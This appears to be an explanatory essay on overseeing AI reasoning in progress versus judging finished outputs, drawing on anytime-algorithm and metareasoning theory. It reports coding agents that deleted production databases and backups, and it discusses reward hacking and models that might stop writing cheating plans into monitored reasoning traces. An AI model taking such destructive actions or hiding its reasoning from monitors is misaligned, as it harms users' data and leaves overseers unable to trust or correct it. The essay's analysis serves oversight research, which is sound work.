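# Steering an AI's deliberation in progress versus judging its finished outputs

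## What it means to oversee reasoning in progress or a finished result

Overseeing an AI system means checking its work and correcting it where necessary. An overseer, either a person or another program, can do this while the system is still reasoning or acting, or can wait for the finished result and then accept or reject it. This choice has become practical because developers now build models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and agents that take dozens of actions on a computer with little human involvement. In both cases, an overseer can read the work and intervene before there is a result.

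A website migration in February 2026 shows what an overseer can do at each stage. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a site to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Terraform relies on a "state file" that lists what already exists.

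Before the work began, Grigorev could decide where to host the new site and check the plan. The agent recommended keeping the site separate from the infrastructure of an existing course platform. He combined them anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and let the agent run Terraform's planning and execution commands without reviewing the plan himself.

Halfway through, Grigorev noticed that Terraform was creating a long list of resources that should already have existed. He stopped the agent, asked why, and learned that Terraform was treating the account as empty because the state file was still on his old computer. Fortune (2026) traced the incident to this small mistake in setting up a new laptop. The interruption worked, but some duplicates had already been created. Grigorev told the agent to delete them and fetched the old state file. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current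 state file with it, which he did not notice. The agent then proposed finishing the clean-up with Terraform's "destroy" command because Terraform had created the resources. The reasoning seemed logical to him, and he let the command run.

At the end he could only assess the damage. The production database was gone, along with two and a half years of course submissions and its automatic snapshots. AWS support found a copy he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

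Grigorev's final check was quick and accurate, but it came too late to protect anything because the result had already taken effect. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code explains that the program saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edit, but that it cannot do the same for actions on databases and other remote systems. Waiting for the finished output is therefore reasonable for a draft or a piece of code, but not for a command against live data.

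A person watching an AI work may still be too slow to stop a mistake. In April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Someone at the screen would have had little chance to read the command, understand it and stop it.

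### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Developers train a reasoning model to write an extended working-out before it commits to an answer. This working-out is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, the model typically restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail. The guide gives a small example, in which the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder:

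1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero, 21, is the answer.

Suppose an overseer had halted the model after the first line and demanded an answer. The model's working answer, the one it would give if its reasoning stopped at that point, might well have been 147. That is wrong, since 147 does not divide 462. The cutoff would have been a premature stop, meaning one that leaves a wrong answer which further reasoning would have corrected. The second line already gives 21, and the third only confirms it. Stopping after the second line would have saved a third of the work but skipped the check. Computer scientists use the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can return a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and usually a better one the longer it runs.

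The trace is part of the computation as well as a record of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the design of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. The trace may still be incomplete, because a model can do some reasoning inside its layers without putting it into words. A model could also, in principle, use words in a sense that no reader could decode.

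Anthropic's customers never receive the raw reasoning trace. They receive at most a summary written by a different model, and the company's recent models return no reasoning text by default. A developer and a customer who oversee the same model therefore work from different evidence.

### How an agent alternates reasoning with action

An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It reasons, acts, reads what the tool returns, and reasons again. If a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. OpenAI describes its own coding agents as alternating in the same way between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing a file. A monitor is a program that reads a system's reasoning or actions and flags problems. In OpenAI's experiments, a monitor had access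 to the agent's reasoning, its intermediate actions and its final output.

An overseer can step in at any gap between an agent's actions. Claude Code users can press the escape key, which cancels the running action at once and leaves the agent waiting for instructions, or they can type a correction while the agent keeps working, which the model reads only when the current action has finished. The difference is trivial while the agent is searching files, but during a deletion a typed correction may arrive too late.

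An overseer can also decide in advance which actions need approval. In Anthropic's Claude Code, "plan mode" has the agent explore and write a proposal, and normally blocks edits to the source files until the user approves the proposal. In "manual mode", the agent stops for permission before most file edits, commands and network requests. In "auto mode", now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews most actions before they run and blocks those it classes as risky. Auto mode partly addresses the problem of the nine-second deletion, because a program can check a command faster than a person can. But the overseer is then itself an AI system, and Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety.

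### Training by reward

Stopping or correcting an agent affects one piece of work, while training affects all the work that follows. In reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program or a person scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

What the score measures is up to the developer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward for a problem $x$ and a final answer $y$ as

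$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

which is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. A process reward adds up scores for the steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ of the trace, judging each in the light of the steps before it:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the score for step $z_t$.

In the divisor problem, suppose the process reward gives one point for each valid line. The trace above earns 1 under the outcome reward and 3 under the process reward. A trace that miscalculated the second remainder as 20 but still ended with 21 would earn the full outcome reward and lose a point under the process reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. The set-up gave the models no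 incentive to hide anything.

Outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer, but they carry little information, because a single number does not show which of fifty steps went wrong. Process rewards locate the fault, but they are harder to collect and, if the developer specifies them badly, easier for a model to exploit. Both kinds can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

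Outcome supervision uses outcome feedback alone, but the steps can still be observed. As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally defines it, the learner sees the whole sequence of steps and the final result, but has no labels for which steps were correct. Process supervision adds those labels. The choice between the two is partly one of degree, because partial supervision lies between them, with a label at every $k$-th step. At $k = 1$ this is close to full process supervision, and once $k$ reaches the length of the task it becomes outcome supervision.

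### Four types of oversight

The distinction between steps and results applies outside training too. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, describes supervision of the reasoning process both in training and at inference, when people use the finished model. There are therefore four types of oversight, since either steps or results can be overseen, in training or at inference.

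| | Oversight of steps | Oversight of results |
|---|---|---|
| **During training** | A grader scores each line of a mathematical solution, and the scores adjust the model. | A program checks the final answer, and only a correct one earns a reward. |
| **During use** | A user approves or refuses each command before an agent runs it. | A radiologist corrects the errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. |

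The radiologist example comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight. The paper classes it as "real-time" oversight because the correction comes before the report can do harm. In "systemic" oversight, by contrast, a designer watches performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. Real-time oversight in this sense can consist entirely of judging finished outputs, so it differs from mid-course intervention, which means stopping, correcting or redirecting a system before it has finished reasoning or acting.

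Whether something is a step or a finished result also depends on where the task ends. When Grigorev's agent proposed its destroy command, the proposal was both the finished result of some reasoning and one step in a longer clean-up. A user who approves commands one by one is judging small finished results, and may never look at the reasoning behind them.

### Reading, intervening and rewarding

An overseer may be able to read a system's reasoning, intervene in it, or reward or penalise it in training. Arguments about oversight often fail to distinguish these three powers.

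A monitor that reads the reasoning trace and flags what looks suspicious doesn't change the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues write that the overseer could then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. All three options act on what the system delivers or does and leave its reasoning unchanged.

Intervening changes the run in progress. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by the effort they demand, with the example of a self-parking car. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the car and let it resume once they have passed. To keep the car off the roots of a tree, the driver can steer for a while or change the distance at which the car turns. In each case the automatic system then takes over again, unchanged. Herrmann treats review as a precondition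 of this kind of control, since a person has to see that something is going wrong to react. A cutoff, however, can stop a run without anyone reviewing it. Anthropic lets programmers set a strict limit on the combined tokens for reasoning and response, and a run can reach that limit in the middle of its reasoning.

Rewarding a model changes it, and so changes every trace it writes later. Gaube and colleagues count retraining as a form of intervention, whereas Herrmann uses the term only for temporary changes. Herrmann's narrower usage is more helpful here, because rewarding the trace can alter the evidence that later readers depend on. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the reward depends solely on the outcome, training shapes the trace only indirectly, through its contribution to a good answer. The trace may then contain things that training would have penalised in the answer, such as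 a plan to cheat. If a developer penalises such plans in the trace, the model may stop planning to cheat, or it may just stop writing the plans down.

Developers who intend only to read a model's reasoning can accidentally let it affect training. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it does not train against monitoring of the chain of thought, but disclosed two exceptions. First, some training examples drawn from earlier models' transcripts had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. Second, a technical error let the reward code see reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in computer use, office tasks and a small group of science and engineering problems. The company does not know how far the error affected the model's reasoning. Even if the reward code never sees the traces, reading them may still influence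 training over time, because a developer who finds a reward hack in them and repairs the training task changes the next round of training.

Some researchers think the separation is a mistake. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train explicitly for monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from its trace. Its method rewards traces for carrying information about the output, without rewarding or penalising any particular behaviour.

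### Three positions and four questions

Advocates of steering want the overseer to correct errors where they arise, by giving feedback on individual steps during training and by stopping or redirecting the system during use. They expect this to teach sound methods and to prevent harm that judging the output afterward cannot undo.

Advocates of judging results would let the system reason without intervention and focus on testing what it produces. They argue that results are easier to check than reasoning, and that a step that looks odd may still lead to a right answer.

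A third group wants overseers to read the trace and act on any misconduct it reveals, but not to steer the reasoning itself. They fear that steering would ruin the trace's value as evidence.

The choice between steering a model's reasoning and judging its results depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether feedback on steps teaches a model more than feedback on results, whether that means more correct answers, more valid reasoning, or both. The second is whether a model can absorb a good correction partway through without losing the useful work it has already done. The third is how often stopping a model early leaves it with a wrong working answer that it would have corrected. The fourth is how much time and attention intervening takes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts, which is equally consistent with a well-behaved agent and an inattentive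 overseer.

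## Anytime algorithms and what can be promised when thinking is cut short

An overseer who stops a system early has to use the answer it has so far. The likely quality of that answer depends on how answers improve with computing time. Computer scientists studied this relationship in the late 1980s with robots and medical software in mind.

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term "anytime algorithm". Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct classification is useless once the object has gone. A procedure that gives no answer until it finishes, after ten seconds, is no help with an object that reaches the end in five.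 Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that could be suspended and resumed with negligible overhead, would return some answer whenever they were stopped, and would give answers that improved in a well-behaved way with more time.

Eric Horvitz had developed a similar idea for medical decisions under the name "flexible computation". In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 paper later reissued online, Horvitz (2013) objects to treating an unfinished computation as worthless. He describes an automated system in an intensive care unit that must estimate the probability of a respiratory condition before deciding on a costly treatment. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that shrinks with delay. The product rises and then falls,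 and the best time to stop is at its peak, even though the estimate would go on improving.

### Performance profiles and the cost of time

A performance profile describes how answer quality depends on computing time. In *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003) explain how to build one by running the algorithm on representative problems, recording the quality of its answer at small intervals, and summarising the results as a table or a fitted curve.

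*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) distinguishes three measures of an answer's quality: certainty (how likely it is to be correct), accuracy (how close it is to the exact answer) and specificity (how much detail it gives). A half-finished diagnosis, for example, might correctly identify a penetrating injury without yet naming the object that caused it. For a mathematics problem with a single right answer, certainty is usually the relevant measure.

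Profiles also differ in shape. Dean and Boddy describe a "one-shot" profile, in which quality is zero until a fixed time and constant afterwards, and a profile of diminishing returns, in which each extra second adds less than the one before. Stopping a one-shot procedure just before that fixed time loses the whole result, whereas stopping a procedure with diminishing returns slightly early, late in its run, loses little.

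To decide when to stop, an overseer also needs to know how much delay reduces an answer's value. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) defines a time-dependent utility $U(q, t)$ as the value of having an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$. In the simplest case, it is the answer's value ignoring time, minus a penalty for the time taken.

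Suppose that quality follows the profile $1 - e^{-t/10}$ and that each unit of time costs 0.02. The net utility of stopping at time $t$ is then

$$U(t) = 1 - e^{-t/10} - 0.02t.$$

Continuing is worthwhile as long as the quality gained exceeds the penalty for the extra time. Quality grows at the rate $0.1e^{-t/10}$, which falls to the penalty rate of 0.02 when $e^{-t/10} = 0.2$, so the best stopping time is $t = 10 \ln 5 \approx 16.1$.

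| Stopping time | Quality | Cost of time | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 16.1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

Stopping at 5 loses more here than running on to 30, although 30 is further from the best time. Stopping anywhere between 12 and 20 loses less than 0.02. If the penalty for delay rises to 0.05 per unit, the best time falls to about 6.9 and the quality reached by then to 0.5. At 0.1 or more, the system should not start thinking at all. Horvitz notes that urgency can also change which method is best. When the patient's condition suddenly worsens, a rough method that improves quickly becomes better than a slower one that would eventually be more precise.

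### The properties of a good anytime algorithm

The calculation above works because the profile is smooth, rising and known in advance. The survey *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) lists the properties that make an anytime algorithm easy to control, each of which helps an overseer in a different way.

| Property | Meaning | What it gives an overseer |
|---|---|---|
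| Measurable quality | Someone can determine exactly how good an answer is, if necessary long afterwards. | The data for a performance profile |
| Recognisable quality | The program can determine this quickly while it is still running. | A reason to stop now, based on the answer in hand |
| Monotone improvement | More time never makes the answer worse. | Assurance that waiting costs only time |
| Consistency | Runs of the same length give answers of similar quality. | Predictions that hold for most single runs |
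| Diminishing returns | The largest gains come early. | A sign, when progress slows, that little remains to gain |
| Interruptibility | The algorithm gives some answer whenever it stops. | Freedom to stop without warning |
| Preemptability | The algorithm can pause and resume at little cost. | Time to inspect the work without losing it |

The quality of a result can be measurable without being recognisable while the algorithm is running. A delivery company can score a route by comparing it with the shortest one, but it has to find the shortest one first, and then it no longer needs the score. Recognition can also be partial. In the divisor problem from the previous section, one division is enough to reject the working answer 147, but the same check would accept 7, which divides both numbers without being their greatest common divisor.

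Recognisable quality also makes monotone improvement easy to achieve. If a program can compare the quality of its answers, it can keep the best one so far and return it when stopped. Otherwise it has to return its latest answer, which may be worse than an earlier one.

Diminishing returns are common, but they seldom hold throughout a run, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. Many algorithms have a set-up phase that produces no improvement. Others stall, switch to a different search technique and start improving again. Their example is a newspaper company that plans overnight delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the best plan gives three hours to one city and two to another and saves 2.5 units of cost. With six hours, the best plan gives all six to the third city and saves 4. An overseer who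 stopped work on the third city because it showed no early progress would miss the largest saving available.

### Contract algorithms and the doubling construction

Some procedures give better answers the more time they have, but must know their time limit before they start. Zilberstein calls these contract algorithms, as opposed to interruptible ones, which can be stopped without warning. For example, a program that searches a tree of possible moves to a fixed depth, given a minute, chooses a depth it can finish in that time. If someone stops it after forty seconds, it may have nothing useful, because it has examined only some of the branches.

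A model that knows its token limit from the start is therefore like a contract algorithm, while an overseer who halts a model without warning is relying on it to be interruptible. A model that performs well under one condition may not perform well under the other.

Any contract algorithm can be made interruptible. The overseer runs it with a limit of 1 unit of time, then restarts it with a limit of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the answer from the last completed run. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published this construction in 1991.

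The drawback is repeated work. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because all the work in that run is wasted. Suppose the interruption comes just before time 15. The runs of 1, 2 and 4 units had finished by time 7, and the run of 8 was about to finish. The best available answer comes from the run of 4, so the system has taken almost 15 units of time to get an answer it could have had in 4, which is almost 3.75 times as long.

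In general, the run of length $2^n$ finishes at time $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1$, and the longest run completed before it has length $2^{n-1}$. The worst-case factor for an interruption during that run is therefore

$$\frac{2^{n+1} - 1}{2^{n-1}} = 4 - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}},$$

which is 3 when $n = 1$, then 3.5, then 3.75, and approaches 4. An interruption just after a run finishes is much cheaper. At time 15 exactly, the run of 8 is complete and the factor is less than 2.

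The best schedule makes each run twice as long as the previous one. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the worst-case factor as $a^2/(a-1)$ when each run is $a$ times as long as the one before. The factor has its minimum of 4 at $a = 2$. It rises to 4.5 at $a = 1.5$, because the system spends too much time on short runs, and also at $a = 3$, because the gaps between finished answers are too long. Greenwald and Zilberstein credit a 1999 paper by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing with the first proof that no other schedule can do better. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that doubling schedules are the only optimal ones under very mild assumptions, but that no schedule can offer any bound if the interruption may come arbitrarily early. The overseer therefore has to allow enough time for at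 least one short run.

Angelopoulos and Kamali interpret the factor as processor speed. On a machine four times as fast, the doubling schedule does as well as a single run planned for a known deadline. Adding processors also helps, and the best possible factor falls to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten, according to Greenwald and Zilberstein.

A forecast of when the interruption will come can also help. Angelopoulos and Kamali show that a correct forecast halves the factor to 2, by timing a long run to finish exactly when the interruption is due, while a wrong forecast still leaves it at no more than 4. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the long run is unfinished and the advantage is lost. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, prove that every schedule with these two factors is equally fragile.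 They also show that a forecast giving a probability distribution over possible times can always bring the factor down to about 2.77, measured on average, while keeping the worst-case limit of 4.

These factors all concern computing time, and the loss in quality depends on the profile. Suppose the contract algorithm follows the curve from the earlier example, with an expected quality of 0.80 after 16.1 units. If the interruption comes at 16.1, the doubling construction guarantees only a completed run of about 4 units, with an expected quality of 0.33. The schedule 1, 2, 4, 8 happens to reach 0.55 at that moment because the run of 8 has just finished. This assumes that longer runs give better answers. If they do not, the last completed run may be worse than an earlier one.

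### Three kinds of guarantee

Most performance profiles give only expected quality, which is an average over many problems. That average is useful to someone who runs the system thousands of times and cares about the total. A bound that holds for every instance is stronger. The factor of 4 is one such bound because it covers every possible interruption after the first run, but it limits wasted time, not error. Greenwald and Zilberstein also describe profiles that give the lowest and highest quality an algorithm can produce at each time. Horvitz reserves the word "approximation" for methods with a well-defined margin of error and calls those with uncertain performance "heuristics".

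A certificate is information that comes with a particular answer and shows how good that answer is. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 2013), a 1989 paper reissued online, describes an algorithm that provides one. The algorithm calculates probabilities in a network of related medical facts by splitting the problem into separate cases of known weight and solving the heaviest first. An unsolved case can contribute anything from zero to its full weight, so the algorithm can give exact upper and lower limits on a probability at any time. The gap between those limits is the total weight of the unsolved cases.

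Suppose there are four cases, with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that the probability of the disease is 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second. After solving those two, the algorithm knows that the overall probability is at least

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.69$$

and at most 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89. If a doctor would treat at any probability above 0.6, the remaining cases cannot change the decision and the computation can stop. If the threshold were 0.75, it would have to continue. The limits are only as reliable as the network, however, and a network that misdescribes the patient will produce precise limits around the wrong number.

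Route planners can offer certificates as well. *ARA* (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) presents a planner that quickly finds a poor route, with a proven limit on how far it is from the best one, and tightens that limit as time allows. A reasoning model can provide a certificate for a theorem by producing a proof that a checking program accepts. The model's stated confidence counts as a certificate only if someone has shown that its confidence tracks its accuracy on problems of that kind.

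An average gives no such assurance about a single case. Suppose that a program works on problems with right or wrong answers, and that its answer to each problem is wrong until it finds the right one. If the share of problems solved by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/10}$, the average quality follows the smooth curve of the earlier example, although no single problem improves smoothly. Stopping at 16.1 gives a quality of 0.80, which here means that four answers in five are right and the fifth is wrong, and the profile can't be used to tell which one is wrong.

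An overseer who could recognise a right answer instantly, without losing any utility by checking, would let each problem run until it was solved. That takes 10 units on average and reduces utility by 0.20, for a net utility of 0.80, compared with 0.48 for the best fixed stopping time.

A rising average can also hide answers that get worse. Suppose that 60 of 100 working answers are right at time 10 and 80 are right at time 20. One program might get there by keeping all 60 right answers and correcting 20 others, while another might correct 30 but spoil 10 that were already right. Both programs have the same profile at those times, but extra time is harmless only in the first.

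An average still limits how many answers can be poor. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.80, the average shortfall from 1 is 0.20, so at most 40% of answers can score 0.5 or lower. Separate profiles for different kinds of problem narrow the uncertainty further, though each is still an average over its own group. Conitzer and Sandholm regard such distinctions between problems as necessary for making the best use of computing time.

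### When a reasoning model would count as an anytime algorithm

To be interruptible in Zilberstein's sense, a model must be able to turn an unfinished reasoning trace into a usable answer. An overseer can cut off the trace at any token, but that alone is not enough.

For a model's reasoning to work as an anytime algorithm, its working answer must tend to improve as the reasoning gets longer. A rising average is enough for someone who cares about the total score on many problems. Someone responsible for a single decision also needs to know how often further reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. The model can return its best earlier answer only if it or a separate checker can identify that answer.

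Any profile must be measured on the same model, on similar problems and with the same method of stopping. Svegliato and colleagues note that compiling a profile often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, and that any change to the algorithm means starting again. Developers who replace a model would have to repeat the measurements.

Pausing a model to inspect its reasoning requires only that it resume where it left off. Redirecting it with a correction or a new instruction changes the problem, so a performance profile measured on undisturbed runs no longer applies. The overseer needs evidence about how the model handles corrections.

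An agent that is interrupted may already have changed the world. Grigorev's interrupted migration, for example, left duplicate resources that someone had to remove. For the theory of anytime algorithms to apply to an agent, each intermediate state must also be acceptable, or the overseer must be able to restore an earlier one.

A model's high accuracy in uninterrupted runs does not establish that it will perform reliably when its thinking is cut short. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) found that even highly accurate models can fail unpredictably when interrupted.

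## Metareasoning and when a check or an interruption is worth its cost

The best stopping time in the earlier example, 16.1 units, came from a performance profile that the overseer knew in advance. A particular run may go faster or slower than its profile predicts, so an overseer may do better by looking at the work partway through before deciding whether to let it continue. But looking also takes resources. Metareasoning means deciding how much to think, and about what. In 1958 Herbert Simon, in a passage that Greenwald and Zilberstein quote, described the problem as finding "the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs".

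### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from more thinking, minus its cost. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applied the idea to high-stakes medical decisions, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it further in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In Russell and Wefald's model, the system always has a default action $\alpha$, the best it has found so far, and several computations $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that it could run before acting. The value of a computation is

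$$V(S_i) = U([S_i]) - U([\alpha]),$$

where $U([\alpha])$ is the utility of acting now and $U([S_i])$ is the utility of running the computation first and then acting, with the delay already taken into account. If at least one computation has a positive value, the system should run the one with the highest. Otherwise it should act.

Because computation takes time, it is worthwhile only if its result might change what the system does. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, while not digging is worth 1. The robot has time to test for silver and one other metal. If it finds silver, a test for copper is useless, because even a positive result would not change where the robot digs. A test for gold still has a small value, because a positive result would raise the expected value of that site to 3.33, above the 3 for silver.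 If there is no silver, the copper test is better, since it has an even chance of raising the value of the robot's best option from 1 to 2. The best plan is therefore to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

The easiest way to estimate the value of computation is to assume that the system will take one more step and then act. Greenwald and Zilberstein call this the "meta-greedy" assumption, and it can produce badly wrong estimates.

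Suppose that an answer is worth 40 now and that each further step costs 5. One more step changes nothing, so the net value would fall to 35. A rule that looks one step ahead sees a loss of 5 and stops. But a second step would leave the answer worth either 40 or 80, with equal probability. The expected net value after two steps is

$$\frac{40 + 80}{2} - 2 \times 5 = 50,$$

so stopping now gives up an expected gain of 10.

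Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, prove that the one-step rule is optimal under two conditions. Estimating the value of the next step must take negligible time, and once a further step is not worth its cost, no later step can be worth its cost either. The second condition holds if the expected improvement never grows as quality rises and the cost of each step never falls. The smooth curve in the previous section satisfies the second condition, but the run above does not, because the whole gain comes in the second step. They point out that the expected improvement from bounded conditioning, the algorithm that calculates medical probabilities case by case, may also be flat in the near term and substantial later.

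Svegliato and colleagues measured the effect of this short-sightedness on the travelling salesman problem, in which a program looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They compared two stopping rules that used the same predictions of progress. The rule based only on the next step lost an average of 14% of the achievable utility with 50 cities and 37% with 90. The rule based on the best answer predicted for any later time lost less than 2% at every size. When a simulated robot planned safe paths, however, improvement showed diminishing returns, and the one-step rule did nearly as well as the other.

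### Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring policy

Looking further ahead is harder because the value of continuing depends on later decisions. An overseer who lets a run continue will face another choice at the next check, and another at the one after that. *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) solves this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the deadline, where no choices remain.

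In their example, finishing a task on time gives a reward of 100, each time step subtracts 1, and each step has an even chance of completing one unit of work. A unit therefore takes two steps on average. The steps needed for a 50-unit task would cancel the reward even with plenty of time, so the task is not worth starting. For smaller tasks, the rule gives, for each amount of time remaining, the amount of unfinished work at which the system should give up.

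Hansen and Cohen assumed that checking costs nothing. Hansen and Zilberstein's policy for anytime algorithms includes a cost $C$ for each check. For a single system, in the form that Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, later gave it, the value of having an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$ is

$$V(q,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\, \max \begin{cases} \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\, U(q', t + \Delta t) & \text{(run, then stop)} \\[4pt] \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\, V(q', t + \Delta t) - C & \text{(run, check, decide again)} \end{cases}$$

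The terms have the following meanings:

- $\Delta t$ is the length of time to run before doing anything else. Running for zero time and then stopping means stopping now.
- $\Pr(q' \mid q, \Delta t)$ is the probability that the answer will have quality $q'$ after that time, given that it has quality $q$ now. It comes from records of earlier runs.
- $U(q', t + \Delta t)$ is the utility of stopping with that answer at that time. The first line averages it over all the qualities the answer might have, because nobody looks before the run stops.
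- $V(q', t + \Delta t)$ is the value of reaching the same point with the choice still open. It is at least as high as $U$, because stopping remains possible.
- $C$ is the price of learning the quality and so being able to choose.

A program can calculate the whole policy in advance as a table. For each quality and time, the table gives how much longer to run and whether to check at the end of that interval.

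To see how the policy works, suppose the run in the earlier example can last up to four steps. If the answer is still worth 40 after two steps, the next two are again equally likely to leave it at 40 or raise it to 80. If it has reached 80, it will stay there.

Working backwards, consider the choice after two steps. An answer worth 80 has a net value of 70, and more time would only reduce that, so the run should stop. An answer worth 40 has a net value of 30, but two more steps would give 60 or 20, an average of 40, so the run should continue. An overseer who checks at this point can expect

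$$\frac{70 + 40}{2} - C = 55 - C.$$

Without a check, the best result is 50, from stopping the run after either two or four steps. The check is therefore worth making if it subtracts less than 5 from the result. Checking after the first or third step wouldn't help because nothing changes then, and checking after the fourth would be too late to affect the run.

### How often to check

Frequent checks catch a stalled or finished run sooner, but each one uses some of the overseer's resources. *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) describes a continuum from observing the world after every action to never observing it. If observation has a cost, the best strategy is probably somewhere in between, and the interval can vary with the situation so that a system looks more often when it needs to.

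Carlin and Zilberstein note that a system should check at every step if checking uses no resources. Otherwise, a check's value depends on how close the decision is between stopping and continuing. If delay does very little harm compared with the likely improvement, the run should continue whatever a check might show, and if delay does great harm, it should stop at once. A check is useful between these extremes, when its result could determine which choice is better. Checks are also more useful when runs differ widely, because a check on a predictable run reveals little.

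Carlin and Zilberstein's experiment with two simulated rovers shows that the best time to check progress can vary. The rovers had to plan which rocks to sample, each with its own anytime algorithm, and both stopped planning as soon as either one stopped. Checking progress took about a quarter of a time step. When the researchers calculated each rover's policy assuming the other would keep going, neither rover checked. At the lowest starting quality, each ran for four steps and then stopped. When they calculated the two policies together, with checks taking just as long, one rover ran for three steps before its first check and the other for only one.

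Some overseers must set their check times in advance, as a manager does when scheduling reviews. *Monitoring with Limited Information* studies a decision maker who can observe a changing system only a limited number of times. It shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed schedule can secure the same worst-case reward as one that adapts to what each check reveals. This result doesn't extend to the average reward, which adapting may still increase.

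### Noisy estimates and missing history

The policy above assumes that a check reveals the exact quality of the answer. If the check after two steps is right only 80% of the time, the overseer will sometimes stop with an answer worth 40 and sometimes take two more steps when the answer is already worth 80. Stopping after a report of 80 now has an expected net value of 62, and continuing after a report of 40 has an expected net value of 44. The average is 53, so the check is worth at most 3, down from 5. At 50% accuracy, it would be worth nothing because it would be no better than a coin toss.

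Noise also makes the best policy much harder to calculate. After an unreliable check, the overseer does not know the state of the run and must track how likely each state is. According to *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, plans with only three steps and three preconditions were very hard for the best algorithms then available. The paper instead proposes approximate methods that first treat each precondition separately.

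For some problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route, nobody can know the exact quality of a solution until the work is finished. Hansen and Zilberstein note that in these cases a program has to estimate the quality or use a proven limit on the error.

Even an exact measurement of current quality may be insufficient, because one run may still be improving quickly while another at the same quality has been stuck for some time. Hansen and Zilberstein's policy predicts progress from current quality, so it treats both runs alike. They acknowledge that current quality is not always the best predictor.

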